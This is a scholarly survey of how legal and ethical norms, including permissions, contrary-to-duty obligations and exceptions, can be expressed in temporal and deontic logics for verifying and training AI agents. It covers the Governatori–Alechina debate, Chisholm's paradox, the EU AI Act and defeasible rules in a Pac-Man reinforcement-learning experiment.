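The dispute over temporal logic concerns permissions in the rulebook. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, observed that researchers on multi-agent systems and business processes had taken up temporal logic for norms, probably because of its success in verifying industrial systems, without asking whether it represents norms correctly. He doubted that it does, and supported his doubt with a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian legislation:

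1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, except under a court order that authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that nothing is both. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds at the same time, realises its mistake, and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses it for collecting the personal information. But an excuse is not a permission, because a company permitted to collect the information would not need an excuse. Section 3 therefore still forbids the company to collect medical information, and it broke the law when it did. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals,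 including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation. He calls this only a pseudo-empirical check, since proper validation would require a ruling by a court or a similar authority. The sample is small, but his critics accept the legal reading and object only to his formulas.

Governatori reasoned that a prohibition must hold throughout, so he took G ¬p as the natural way to write "p is forbidden". Deontic logic usually treats permission as the dual of obligation, and the dual of G is F, so he wrote "p is permitted" as F p. His first attempt contradicted itself whenever there was a court order, because it then required both G ¬*personal* and F *personal*. He repaired it by writing each exception into the condition of the rule it overrides.

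He introduced an operator, ⊗, for the defence in section 2. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true on a run if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. He needed it because the obvious formula for "if collecting is forbidden and the company collects, then …" begins with G ¬*personal* ∧ *personal*, which is never true.

His final version has four norms, which he tests on a run with no court order at any time. In this run, the company collects personal and medical information at t₁ and destroys the personal information at t₂. The atoms *order*, *personal*, *medical* and *destroy* stand for the court order, the two kinds of collection and the destruction.

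| Norm | Formula | Intended meaning | On this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without an order, do not collect personal information; if you do, destroy it | True: the company collects at t₁ and destroys at t₂ |
| N2 | order → F personal | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted | True: there is no order |
| N3 | G ¬personal → G ¬medical | If personal information is forbidden, so is medical | True: the company does collect personal information |
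| N4 | F personal → F medical | If personal information is permitted, so is medical | True: the company collects both |

The run satisfies all four norms, although the company has illegally collected medical information. N4 is even true because of the illegal act.

The four norms also rule out lawful conduct. A company that obtains a court order and then decides not to collect anything makes N2 false, and so counts as violating a permission. N3 and N4 together are equivalent to F *personal* ↔ F *medical*, so a company with a court order that collects personal but not medical information also breaks the rules. Governatori notices this equivalence and calls it harmless for his purposes. It does not undermine his derivation of the paradox, but it is strong evidence that the fault lies in reading "permitted" as "will happen".

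Governatori expected this objection and partly agreed with it. He argued that F is the natural choice for permission if a permission is the absence of a contrary obligation and prohibitions are written with G. If we reject this reading of F, he argued, LTL has no permissions, and a formalism without permissions could not represent most real laws.

He also explained the paradox without relying on F. When the company destroys the personal information, it reaches a state that is still in some sense legal, despite the violation. In any logic where something is permitted if it is true in at least one legal state, the illegal collection is therefore permitted. He concluded that standard deontic logic has the same paradox and conjectured that other logics of this kind do too.

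The diagnosis also applies to the branching form of permission. If a designer makes V true only for violations that nobody makes up for, there is a run without V on which the company collects personal information and destroys it. The CTL formula for open options is then true of collecting personal information, and if the designer uses that formula for "permitted" in section 3, collecting medical information is permitted too. To avoid this, the designer must also make V true where the company commits a violation that it later makes up for.

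### The reply in three formulas

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied that the paradox comes from N2, N3 and N4, and they repeated the argument in their survey in the Journal of Applied Logics. "Collecting is permitted" and "collecting will happen" mean different things. N4 ought to mean that collecting medical information is no violation under the same conditions as collecting personal information, but it means that if the company is going to collect one, it is going to collect the other. N3 no longer restricts collecting medical information once the company has collected any personal information.

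They then classified runs directly, without translating the norms one by one. With the redundant parts removed, their formulas are:

- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G(¬order ∧ personal → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. If a run does not satisfy the last one, the company never collects medical information without an order, and it always destroys any personal information it collects without authorisation. Such a run is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information without authorisation at least once, and fully compliant if it never does.

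Governatori's run is not fully compliant because the company collects information without an order at t₁. The first two parts of the formula for weak compliance are true, since the company collects personal information at t₁ and destroys it at t₂. The third part is false because the company also collects medical information at t₁. The formula for violating runs is true for the same reason, so the run is classified as violating, which matches the lawyers' view.

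The formula for full compliance is an invariant, and therefore a safety property. The condition for not being in the violating class is not a safety property, because F *destroy* sets no deadline. Alechina and colleagues left out a deadline to stay close to Governatori's version, but they remark that a real law would set one, such as the next state, which would make the condition a safety property. They also suggest that ¬*read* U *destroyed* would express the defence more faithfully, since section 2 requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it. If the company reads the information first, the violation can then be detected immediately, even without a time limit for the destruction.

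Governatori had already answered such a reply in his paper. He granted that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, and that one could always collect the runs that breach no norm and look for formulas that fit them. But he thought this useless, because people would first have to work out which norms hold and when, and then which runs violate them. Besides, a specification derived from a system is bound to be true of that system, so verifying it gives no information.

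The point about verification does not affect the three formulas, because Alechina and colleagues derived them from the act and not from any company's procedures, which could well fail the check. His point about the reasoning is more serious. Section 3 makes the status of medical information depend on whether the collector is *permitted* to collect personal information, but the formulas do not represent this dependence. Alechina and colleagues worked out that the permission requires a court order and wrote *order* in its place. If the legislature amended section 1 so that companies could also collect personal information with consent, the wording of section 3 would stay the same, but someone would have to notice that its formula must change too. That is easy in an act with three sections, but people will miss some cross-references in a long statute full of them. Programs can do part of the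 work by deriving the formulas from rules in a deontic logic.

*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) had already used a similar example against tools that check business processes with temporal logic. In a talk after the exchange, Governatori still maintained that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the law.

### The impossibility theorem

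Neufeld and colleagues pointed out that the two sides mean different things by "representing a norm in LTL". An explicit representation is an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that", which Governatori doubted could exist. An implicit representation is a compliance specification, which Alechina and colleagues provide.

They then proved that explicit representation is impossible. Suppose there were an LTL operator O(p, q) that directly represents "p is obligatory when q", and that a run satisfied the formula for a norm exactly when it complied with the norm. The only other assumption is that there is at least one obligation with which some run complies. The proof takes four steps:

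1. Let σ be a run that complies with "p is obligatory when q". Then σ satisfies O(p, q).
2. Since O(p, q) means that p is obligatory when q, its negation ¬O(p, q) must mean that p is not obligatory when q. This is a permission to leave p undone.
3. No run violates a permission, so σ complies with this one, and therefore σ satisfies ¬O(p, q).
4. σ now satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

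The argument depends on the difference between complying with a norm and making a formula true. No run can make both a formula and its negation true, but a run can comply with both an obligation and the permission that contradicts it, because every run complies with the permission.

For example, the rule against vacuuming while the man sleeps has the compliance specification G(asleep → ¬vacuuming). The negation of this formula is F(asleep ∧ vacuuming), which means that at some point the robot vacuums while he is asleep. The negation of the *norm*, however, is that the robot is permitted to vacuum while he is asleep. A robot that never vacuums complies with this permission but makes F(asleep ∧ vacuuming) false.

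One could block the contradiction by weakening step 3, so that formulas must match compliance only for obligations and not for their negations. But the operator would then fail the first condition, because it would no longer mean "obligatory". Its negation would be true on exactly the runs that break the norm, so "it is not obligatory to keep quiet" would mean that the robot has made a noise when it shouldn't have.

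The proof uses only the fact that every run satisfies either a formula or its negation, but not both. It does not depend on "next" or "until", so any more expressive logic of runs that kept this either-or property would have the same problem. Standard deontic logic avoids the problem because the truth of O p does not depend on what the agent does, so the negation of O p can express a permission.

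The theorem does not affect compliance specifications, because their negations need not have a normative meaning. If the robot must stay out of the bedroom at night but may enter when an alarm sounds, the specification is G(night ∧ ¬alarm → ¬bedroom), and the strong permission appears only as the condition ¬alarm. Neufeld and colleagues also mention that LTL cannot describe every set of runs. A standard example is the requirement that something hold at every second position, with the other positions left free. This matters little for a robot, because the designer can add a clock to the model and refer to the clock's states.

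Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL is often enough to prove that an agent complies, although, as Governatori points out, it has no operator for obligation or permission. Representing permissions as atoms meets much of his separate demand that they play a part in the reasoning.

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic that distinguishes explicit evidence against a prohibition, its version of strong permission, from a lack of evidence for the prohibition. Permissions in this logic can also last until an event or deadline. A customer's permission to return a product ends when the customer returns it or the deadline passes. A permission to leave quarantine during an emergency lasts until the emergency ends, however often the person uses it.

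Soldà and colleagues translate a fragment of their logic into LTL by giving each deontic statement its own atom and combining the rules that establish it into an "if and only if" formula. In this fragment, no rule's conclusion may concern an earlier state than its conditions, and no statement may support itself through a cycle of rules. Under these restrictions, the LTL formula stays reasonably small.

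The privacy act is simple enough to treat in the same spirit. Let *may-personal* and *may-medical* be atoms for the two permissions, with the rules

G(may-personal ↔ order) and G(may-medical ↔ may-personal).

The company breaks section 3 wherever *medical* is true and *may-medical* is false. On Governatori's run there is no order at t₁, so both permissions are absent and collecting medical information is a violation. Destroying the personal information at t₂ does not affect this violation, because *may-personal* depends only on the order. If the legislature adds consent as a second ground for collecting personal information, the designer replaces *order* with *order* ∨ *consent* in the first rule and keeps the rule for section 3 unchanged. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because the negation of *may-personal* means only that the company lacks a permission, not that it has broken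 a rule.

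## Obligations that arise when another is violated

Section 2 of the privacy act tells a company what to do after it has collected personal information illegally. Such rules are common because people who write rules expect others to break some of them. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation, called the primary obligation. For instance, the care agency might rule that the robot must not be in the bathroom with the man, but that if it is, it must switch off its camera. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963 that the deontic logics of his day could not adequately represent such rules.

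### Chisholm's four sentences

Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, goes through Chisholm's example in detail. It consists of four sentences:

1. A certain man ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four could easily be true together. Write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". Standard deontic logic then gives:

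| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O g | first sentence |
| 2 | O(g → t) | second sentence |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | third sentence |
| 4 | ¬g | fourth sentence |
| 5 | O¬t | from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | O g → O t | from line 2, since O(p → q) → (O p → O q) |
| 7 | O t | from lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | from line 7, by axiom D |

Lines 5 and 8 contradict each other.

The second and third sentences look alike in English, but the table puts O in front of the whole conditional in the second and inside it in the third. Formalizing them the same way removes the contradiction, but it makes one of them follow from another sentence, whereas Chisholm's sentences seem to be independent. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first, because the man goes in every acceptable world, which makes the conditional trivially true there. We also can no longer derive that he ought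 not to tell them, which is the advice he needs. If instead the second sentence becomes g → O t, it follows from the fourth, because any conditional with a false "if" part is true. Pasotti remarks that, on this reading, it is just as true that if he goes, he ought to shave a baboon.

Giving up axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the man would still be obliged both to tell his neighbours and not to tell them, although nothing in the story puts him in a dilemma. Even without axiom D, two contradictory obligations also make everything obligatory, because a contradiction implies everything.

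Even without a contradiction, the logic can combine the two duties in a strange way. Suppose a holiday cottage must not have a dog, must have a warning sign if it does have a dog, and has a dog. In standard deontic logic, it follows that there ought to be no dog and a sign warning of it. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this the "pragmatic oddity". Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022), in *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, accept that both obligations are in force at once and object only to joining them, since nobody could comply with the result. Their defeasible logic joins two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other, and a program can determine in polynomial time which ones may be joined.

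### Gentle murder

The man in Chisholm's story would tell his neighbours before he set out, so his two duties concern different times. In 1984, James Forrester gave a shorter example without this time difference. Its premises are that you ought not to kill, that if you kill, you ought to kill gently, and that you do kill.

It follows that you ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so "if you kill gently, you kill" is a necessary truth, and in standard deontic logic every necessary truth is obligatory. By the same step as on line 6 of the table, if you ought to kill gently, you ought to kill. So you ought to kill, which contradicts your obligation not to. If "if you kill gently, you kill" merely happened to be true, we could not put O in front of it, and the argument would fail.

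Meeting the second duty in this example violates the first at the same moment. The bathroom rule is similar if the agency words it as "if the robot is in the bathroom with him, it must be there with its camera off", because a robot with its camera off is still in the bathroom with him.

In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot argue that we need some form of the step from "you ought to kill gently" to "you ought to kill", since anyone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. They think the unwanted conclusion arises because standard deontic logic sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas "if you kill, kill gently" compares unacceptable worlds with each other.

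### Ranking situations

Bengt Hansson and David Lewis developed logics that make this comparison. Their dyadic operator takes two formulas, and O(p | q) means "given q, p is obligatory". Possible worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(p | q) is true if some world where q and p both hold is better than every world where q holds and p does not. Roughly, p holds in the best of the q-worlds. An unconditional obligation O p is O(p | true), so p holds in the best worlds of all.

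In the gentle murder example, we can rank worlds without killing highest, worlds with only gentle killing below them, and worlds with brutal killing lowest. O(¬kill | true) and O(gentle | kill) are then both true without contradiction, because they concern the best worlds in different sets.

However, O(gentle | kill) and the fact that you kill no longer imply that you ought to kill gently. The Internet Encyclopedia attributes this dilemma to the logician Job van Eck. A conditional obligation that never yields an unconditional one is hard to take seriously, but if it always yields one, the contradictions return. José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid the dilemma by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this makes obligations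 too easy to escape. Someone who has decided to break a promise can still change their mind, so the duty to keep it should still guide them.

A second difficulty is that the logic puts few limits on the ranking. Suppose the rules forbid offering anyone a cigarette and also say "if you kill, offer a cigarette first". On the Hansson-Lewis reading, these rules do not conflict, because the best worlds with a killing may be worlds in which the killer offers a cigarette. Prakken and Sergot find this plausible on one reading of the second rule, but on another the legislator has made a mistake, because a rule for killers should respect the other prohibitions that still apply to them, and the ban on killing is the only one they can no longer obey. Prakken and Sergot tried to capture this second reading by requiring bad worlds to resemble good ones as far as possible, but concluded that the usual method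 of adding conditions to the ranking could not do it.

### Separating times and separating actions

Another repair specifies when each obligation holds. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, because you ought to keep the promise and would then have nothing to apologise for. Once you have failed to help her on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday. The two obligations require opposite things but hold at different times. This also answers van Eck's dilemma, because a conditional obligation yields an unconditional one only when its condition is past or can no longer be avoided.

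Adding dates to obligations doesn't resolve the gentle murder example, because both duties concern the same act. It also doesn't resolve the cottage example if the rules add that there must be no warning sign when there is no dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses these cottage rules in a temporal logic, with the same date on every part, and derives the same contradiction as before.

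In 1988, John-Jules Meyer proposed separating actions from the states in which agents perform them. In his logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after any performance of the action α. An action is forbidden if it always leads to a state where the violation atom V is true, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. Chisholm's first three sentences then become "going is obligatory", "after going, telling is obligatory" and "after not going, not telling is obligatory". They are consistent because the two duties about telling arise in different states. In this translation, though, the man's duty to tell his neighbours arises after he goes, when telling them would be of little use.

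Meyer's logic has worse faults. Without an extra predicate for completed actions, it can't express that the man does not go, and its version of the third sentence follows from the first. This second fault arises because, as Albert Anglberger proved, once an agent has done something forbidden in this logic, every further action is forbidden too. Both telling and not telling are then forbidden, and hence both are obligatory. If we add the principle that obligations never conflict, it follows that the agent could not have done the forbidden thing, so no possible action is forbidden.

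Separating actions from states also fails when both obligations concern actions or both concern states. Killing and killing gently, for example, are both actions, while a cottage rule that there must be no fence, and that any fence must be white, concerns only states. Some rules also lack an obvious agent. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not.

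### Violations and exceptions

A tempting shortcut is to treat the contrary-to-duty rule as an exception that overrides the primary one. Prakken and Sergot show what goes wrong by adding a third rule about the fence:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The third rule is an exception to the first. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has not violated the first rule, because it does not apply there. An inland owner with a white fence has followed the second rule but has still violated the first, and must pay any fine for that violation. If the second rule overrode the first, the inland owner would owe no fine.

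The same mistake is easy to make in a temporal formula. The permission to enter the bedroom when an alarm sounds belongs in the condition of the prohibition, as in G(night ∧ ¬alarm → ¬bedroom). If the camera rule were treated this way, the bathroom ban would apply only when the camera is on, and the robot would be allowed to join the man as long as it did not film him.

### Article 20 of the EU AI Act

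Contrary-to-duty rules also occur in legislation on AI. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds one in Article 20(1) of the act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. If a provider has reason to consider that a system it has put on the market does not meet these requirements, Article 20(1) requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate.

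Lawniczak puts this into Chisholm's form:

1. High-risk systems ought to comply with the requirements.
2. If a system does not comply, its provider ought to take corrective action.
3. If a system complies, its provider must not take corrective action.
4. The system does not comply.

According to a footnote, "need not" might be a better reading of the third sentence than "must not". Standard deontic logic can derive a contradiction from the "must not" version, as it did for Chisholm's man, but not from the "need not" version, because no sentence then implies a duty to leave the system alone. The pragmatic oddity remains, since the logic still implies that the system ought to comply and that its provider ought to correct it. "Need not" seems right, because Article 20(1) does not forbid providers to improve a compliant system. On that reading, the act gives an example of a contrary-to-duty rule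 but not of Chisholm's full puzzle.

The fit is also loose because the provider's duty depends on what it believes or has reason to believe. A provider with good but misleading evidence that its system is defective must act even though nobody has violated anything. If the system is defective but nobody has reason to suspect it, there is a violation but no duty to correct it. A designer monitoring compliance with Article 20 therefore needs separate atoms for "the system does not comply" and "the provider has reason to think the system does not comply".

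In other articles, one agent's failure creates an obligation for another. Authorities designate notified bodies, which assess whether AI systems conform to the act. Article 36(4) requires the authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if it concludes that the body no longer meets its requirements.

Lawniczak used the proof assistant Isabelle to encode selected contrary-to-duty rules from the act in Carmo and Jones's logic. Isabelle's automated tools could reason with these rules correctly, so logics of this kind are usable on real legal texts, at least on small parts of them.

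### Full and weak compliance

Detecting violations during verification does not require any of these logics. The designer can use numbered violation atoms, with V₁ true when the robot is in the bathroom with the man and V₂ true when it films him there. If the robot goes in and films him, both atoms are true, and no contradiction follows. The difficulty returns when the designer has to specify which runs are good enough.

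Neufeld and colleagues define two standards. A run is fully compliant if it violates no obligation. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, the set of norms contains another obligation whose condition is exactly that violation, and the run complies with it. If the primary obligation is "p, when q", the contrary-to-duty obligation must have a condition equivalent to q ∧ ¬p. Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, whereas Alechina and colleagues treated the two classes as separate when they classified runs under the privacy act.

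Their first proposition is that under full compliance the contrary-to-duty obligation makes no difference. If we delete it from the set of norms, exactly the same runs are fully compliant. To see why, take a run that complies with the primary obligation. The state q ∧ ¬p never occurs on it, so the contrary-to-duty obligation never comes into force and the run can't violate it. In formulas, with r as the content of the second obligation,

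G(q → p) ∧ G(q ∧ ¬p → r) is equivalent to G(q → p).

For the robot, full compliance is just G ¬together. This formula doesn't contain the camera rule, so a designer who verifies it doesn't need to write that rule down.

The second proposition is that the primary obligation makes no difference under weak compliance. Suppose a run is weakly compliant with the norms that remain after we delete the primary obligation. The run then complies with the contrary-to-duty obligation. If we restore the primary obligation, the run may violate it, but the contrary-to-duty obligation covers each violation, so the run is still weakly compliant. The specification for the two norms together is G(q ∧ ¬p → r). This is G(together → ¬filming) for the robot and G(kill → gentle) for the gentle murder. A run with ten gentle killings satisfies the second formula.

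Both propositions assume that no other obligation in the set conflicts with these two. Without this assumption, deleting the primary obligation could bring back a weaker norm that it had overridden. The second proposition has two further conditions:

- No other norm may depend on the primary obligation being in force. Suppose the robot must keep its door sensor on whenever it is obliged to stay out of the bathroom. If we delete the obligation to stay out, the duty about the sensor never applies, and a run on which the sensor is off passes when it should fail.
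- The contrary-to-duty obligation must not have a contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. Suppose the robot must delete any recording it makes in the bathroom, and it goes in, films the man and deletes the recording at once. If the ban on going in is no longer in the set, the only violation is the filming, which the deletion covers. With the ban in the set, the run fails, because the robot also violated the ban and did not keep the camera off.

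The proof also requires that the primary obligation not itself be the contrary-to-duty obligation of an earlier one, a condition that Neufeld and colleagues leave out. Suppose a customer must pay on time, must pay interest if the payment is late, and must return the goods if the payment is late and no interest is paid. A customer who pays late with interest is weakly compliant. If we delete the duty to pay interest, the same customer is no longer weakly compliant, because neither of the remaining duties has lateness alone as its condition. This does not affect the usual case of two norms, but it means a program can't simply delete every primary obligation from a long contract.

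A comparison of three runs shows what the two formulas leave out:

| Run | Full: G ¬together | Weak: G(together → ¬filming) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays out | true | true |
| It goes in with the camera off | false | true |
| It goes in and films | false | false |

The two norms distinguish three kinds of conduct, but each formula divides runs into only two groups. A robot that has gone in violates the full specification whether or not it switches off its camera, and it can satisfy the weak one either by staying out or by going in with the camera off. Combining the formulas does not separate all three kinds. Since every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, joining the two with "and" gives the full specification again, and joining them with "or" gives the weak one.

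A designer can still check the two formulas separately. If the full one holds on every run, the robot never goes in. If only the weak one holds, the robot may go in but never films there. This check is useful for a finished robot but less so for training one, because an agent that only has to satisfy the weak formula has no reason to follow the primary norm when breaking it is advantageous. In a game that Neufeld and colleagues designed, the best path that the weak formula allows breaks the primary norm. The norms express a preference for compliance, and for repair if the agent fails to comply.

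Neufeld and colleagues suggest training agents on several objectives at once, so that they aim for full compliance where possible and fall back on weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely. They also suggest using LDLf, a more expressive logic of finite runs that can express weak compliance more naturally than LTL. LDLf might make the formulas easier to write, but no single formula can express the preference for full over weak compliance, because a formula about single runs is either true or false of each run. The preference must be specified outside the formula, for instance by ranking violations or by using a model that marks which runs are free of failures, as in the branching-time logic RoCTL*.

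### Repairs with and without a time limit

Both specifications for the robot are safety properties, because a single state is enough to show a violation. Many repairs come later than the violation, however. Suppose the robot must report to the agency after it has been in the bathroom with the man. If the rule sets no time limit, the weak specification is

G(together → F report).

Like the rule about falls without a deadline, this is not a safety property. With a limit of two steps, the specification becomes

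G(together → (report ∨ X report ∨ XX report)),

which is a safety property.

The time limit matters only for weak compliance. Under full compliance, the duty to report never arises, with or without a limit, and G ¬together is still a safety property. A designer who can keep the robot out of the bathroom entirely therefore doesn't have to worry about repairs that are due "eventually".

The preservation theorem covers all of these formulas, but a proof of G(together → F report) on an abstract model is likely to run into spurious loops, a general problem for liveness properties. Legal texts often leave the time limit vague. Article 20 of the AI Act uses the word "immediately", and anyone checking it as a safety property has to decide how many hours or days that means.

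### When repair makes the conduct lawful

Weak compliance is sometimes the right standard. If a contract lets a customer pay late with interest, the supplier has no complaint once the customer has done so. Governatori and colleagues write an obligation and its compensations as a compensation chain, c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ c₃, with the primary obligation first. Meeting a later obligation compensates for violating the earlier ones. The agent fails to comply with the norm as a whole only if it violates the last obligation, since no further obligation can compensate for that violation.

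Compliance with a chain differs from weak compliance once the chain has three members. Suppose a contract requires a customer to pay on time, or failing that to pay interest, or failing that to return the goods. A customer who only returns the goods complies with the chain but is not weakly compliant in Neufeld and colleagues' sense, because the customer also violated the duty to pay interest, which directly follows the first violation. For long chains, the designer needs a formula that is false only where every obligation in the chain is violated.

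Moral rules usually don't allow compensation. Neufeld and colleagues accept weak compliance for the privacy act, where destroying the data is a legal defence, but reject it for the gentle murder, since a rule about how to kill should not permit killing. Many legal rules also exclude weak compliance. The inland cottage owner still has to pay the fine after painting the fence white, and Article 20(1) contains no wording that makes the sale of a defective AI system lawful once the system is recalled.

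Both kinds of rule can have the same form, "do p, and if you don't, do r", so the designer has to find out from the rest of the rulebook, or from the people who wrote it, whether r makes up for the failure to do p. In the robot's case, the man and his family would presumably say that switching off the camera limits the harm but does not make the intrusion acceptable. The specification should then be G ¬together, with the camera rule kept as a separate requirement for when the robot violates the first.

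### Contrary-to-duty obligations and the value of whole histories

The limits of a two-way division also appear in STIT logic, where obligations depend on the choices open to an agent. John Horty's version assigns a value to each history (a complete course of events) and derives an agent's obligations from those values. With a single agent, one choice is better than another if each of its possible histories has at least as high a value as every history of the other choice, and at least one has a higher value than some history of the other.

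Yuko Murakami showed that, in a version of the logic without temporal operators, the same formulas are valid whether the values are real numbers or just 0 and 1. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, proves that this no longer holds once temporal operators are added. In the proof's example, John and Paul ought to try to work things out. If they both try, each will later have an obligation to thank the other; otherwise, each will later have an obligation to get help from friends. They could violate any of these obligations.

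No assignment of 0 and 1 to whole histories makes this story true. In the simplest case, a single agent can comply or not, and complying must be the better choice. If some history on which the agent complies has the value 0, every history on which it does not comply must also have the value 0, since none may be higher. Otherwise, every history on which the agent complies has the value 1. So after at least one of the two choices, all the remaining histories have the same value. This stays true at every later moment, because time only removes histories. No later choice is then better than any other, so the agent can't have an obligation that it is able to violate. But the story requires such obligations both after compliance and after violation.

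The story is consistent if histories can have more than two values. van Berkel gives a value of 3 or 4 to the histories on which both John and Paul try, and 1 or 2 to the others, so each group can include better and worse ways to continue. Another solution is to keep 0 and 1 but reassign them at each moment. That allows new obligations after a violation, but the values no longer show that a history with a repaired violation is worse than one without any violation. Horty preferred to give each whole history a fixed value, which by the theorem requires more than two values.

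A full compliance specification also gives every run the value true or false. If we tried to derive the robot's obligations from G ¬together in Horty's way, every continuation would have the value "false" once the robot was in the bathroom, whether or not it switched off its camera. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same loss of distinction in terms of formulas in their first proposition.

Adding explicit time to a logic of choice does not solve every contrary-to-duty puzzle. Van Berkel treats only cases in which the second obligation comes into force after the violation, and notes that adding time does not solve the puzzles uniformly. It also creates a practical problem. When Lawniczak encoded a temporal deontic STIT logic in Isabelle for use on the AI Act, the program that searches for finite models found none, presumably because time never ends in this logic and every model is infinite.

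## Compiling exceptions and priorities into a safety formula

A compliance specification such as G(q → p) has no separate place for exceptions, so a designer has to write each one into the condition q. This is easy when there is only one exception, but real rulebooks also have exceptions to exceptions, rules that outrank other rules, and definitions on which many rules depend. Defeasible deontic logic can express all of these directly, and Neufeld and colleagues give rules written in it to a program that generates the temporal formula.

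### Defeasible deontic logic

In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) establishes its conclusion unless there is a good enough reason against it. A defeater (⇝) can only block the opposite of its conclusion, which makes it suitable for permissions. The designer can declare one rule stronger than another. The deontic version of the logic lets rules conclude that something is obligatory and expresses constitutive norms as rules about what is the case.

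Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, illustrates the logic with traffic rules. The following set is an adaptation:

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | red ⇒ O(¬proceed) | At a red light, do not proceed |
| Arrow | arrow ⇝ O(proceed) | If the green arrow is lit, you may proceed |
| Officer | officer ⇒ O(proceed) | If a police officer waves you on, proceed |
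| Turning | right → proceed | Turning right counts as proceeding |

The officer rule is stronger than the red-light rule.

Proving a conclusion defeasibly requires a strict or defeasible rule for it whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters, must also either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule for the original conclusion. That stronger rule can't be a defeater.

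At a red light with no arrow and no officer, nothing opposes the red-light rule, so the car must not proceed. Turning right counts as proceeding under the turning rule, so a car that turns right breaks the red-light rule. When the arrow is lit, the arrow rule blocks the prohibition but creates no duty to proceed. If an officer waves the car on, the officer rule overrides the red-light rule and the car must proceed.

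A permission has to match the prohibition it limits. Suppose drivers may turn right at a red light if it is safe, and the designer writes this as safe ⇝ O(right). This defeater blocks any prohibition on turning right, but the red-light rule prohibits *proceeding*, and turning right counts as proceeding, so the turn is still a violation. When the car has permission to turn right, the repair in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) blocks the conclusion that it turns right. The rule that turning right counts as proceeding then no longer applies, which removes the violation. However, a rule that drivers must signal when they turn right would no longer apply either.

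The logic's main attraction is that a designer can add an exception without editing the rule it limits. Neufeld trained a program on a small version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects food in a maze and can sometimes eat a ghost for extra points. The rules required the player to be benevolent, and specified that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. During training, the program received a penalty whenever a theorem prover found that its action was forbidden. In 1,000 test games, it ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for a program trained without rules. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, left the other rules unchanged, and trained again, the average rose to 0.851.

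### Moving exceptions into conditions by hand

LTL has no defeasible rules, so the exceptions have to go somewhere else. Suppose p is always obligatory, but there is a strong permission to omit it when q. "p is obligatory when not q" has the same violations, and its compliance specification is G(¬q → p). Priorities work similarly. If "p is obligatory when q" outranks "¬p is obligatory when r", the designer keeps the stronger rule and changes the weaker one to "¬p is obligatory when r and not q". The traffic rules become

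G(red ∧ ¬arrow ∧ ¬officer → ¬proceed) ∧ G(officer → proceed).

The designer eliminates the constitutive norm by replacing *proceed* with a list of everything that counts as proceeding, such as *right* ∨ *left* ∨ *straight*.

Exceptions to exceptions are easy to get wrong. Suppose a driver may stay put despite the officer's signal if there is a pedestrian in the road, pedestrian ⇝ O(¬proceed). The logic then derives no obligation either way. The prohibition at a red light does not return, because the officer rule still opposes it and the only rule that could counter the officer rule is a defeater, which cannot defend a conclusion. The correct change is to replace G(officer → proceed) with G(officer ∧ ¬pedestrian → proceed) and leave the other formula as it is. Antoniou and colleagues give a similar example in which birds usually fly, penguins don't, and genetically altered penguins might.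 Given an altered penguin, the logic concludes neither that it flies nor that it doesn't.

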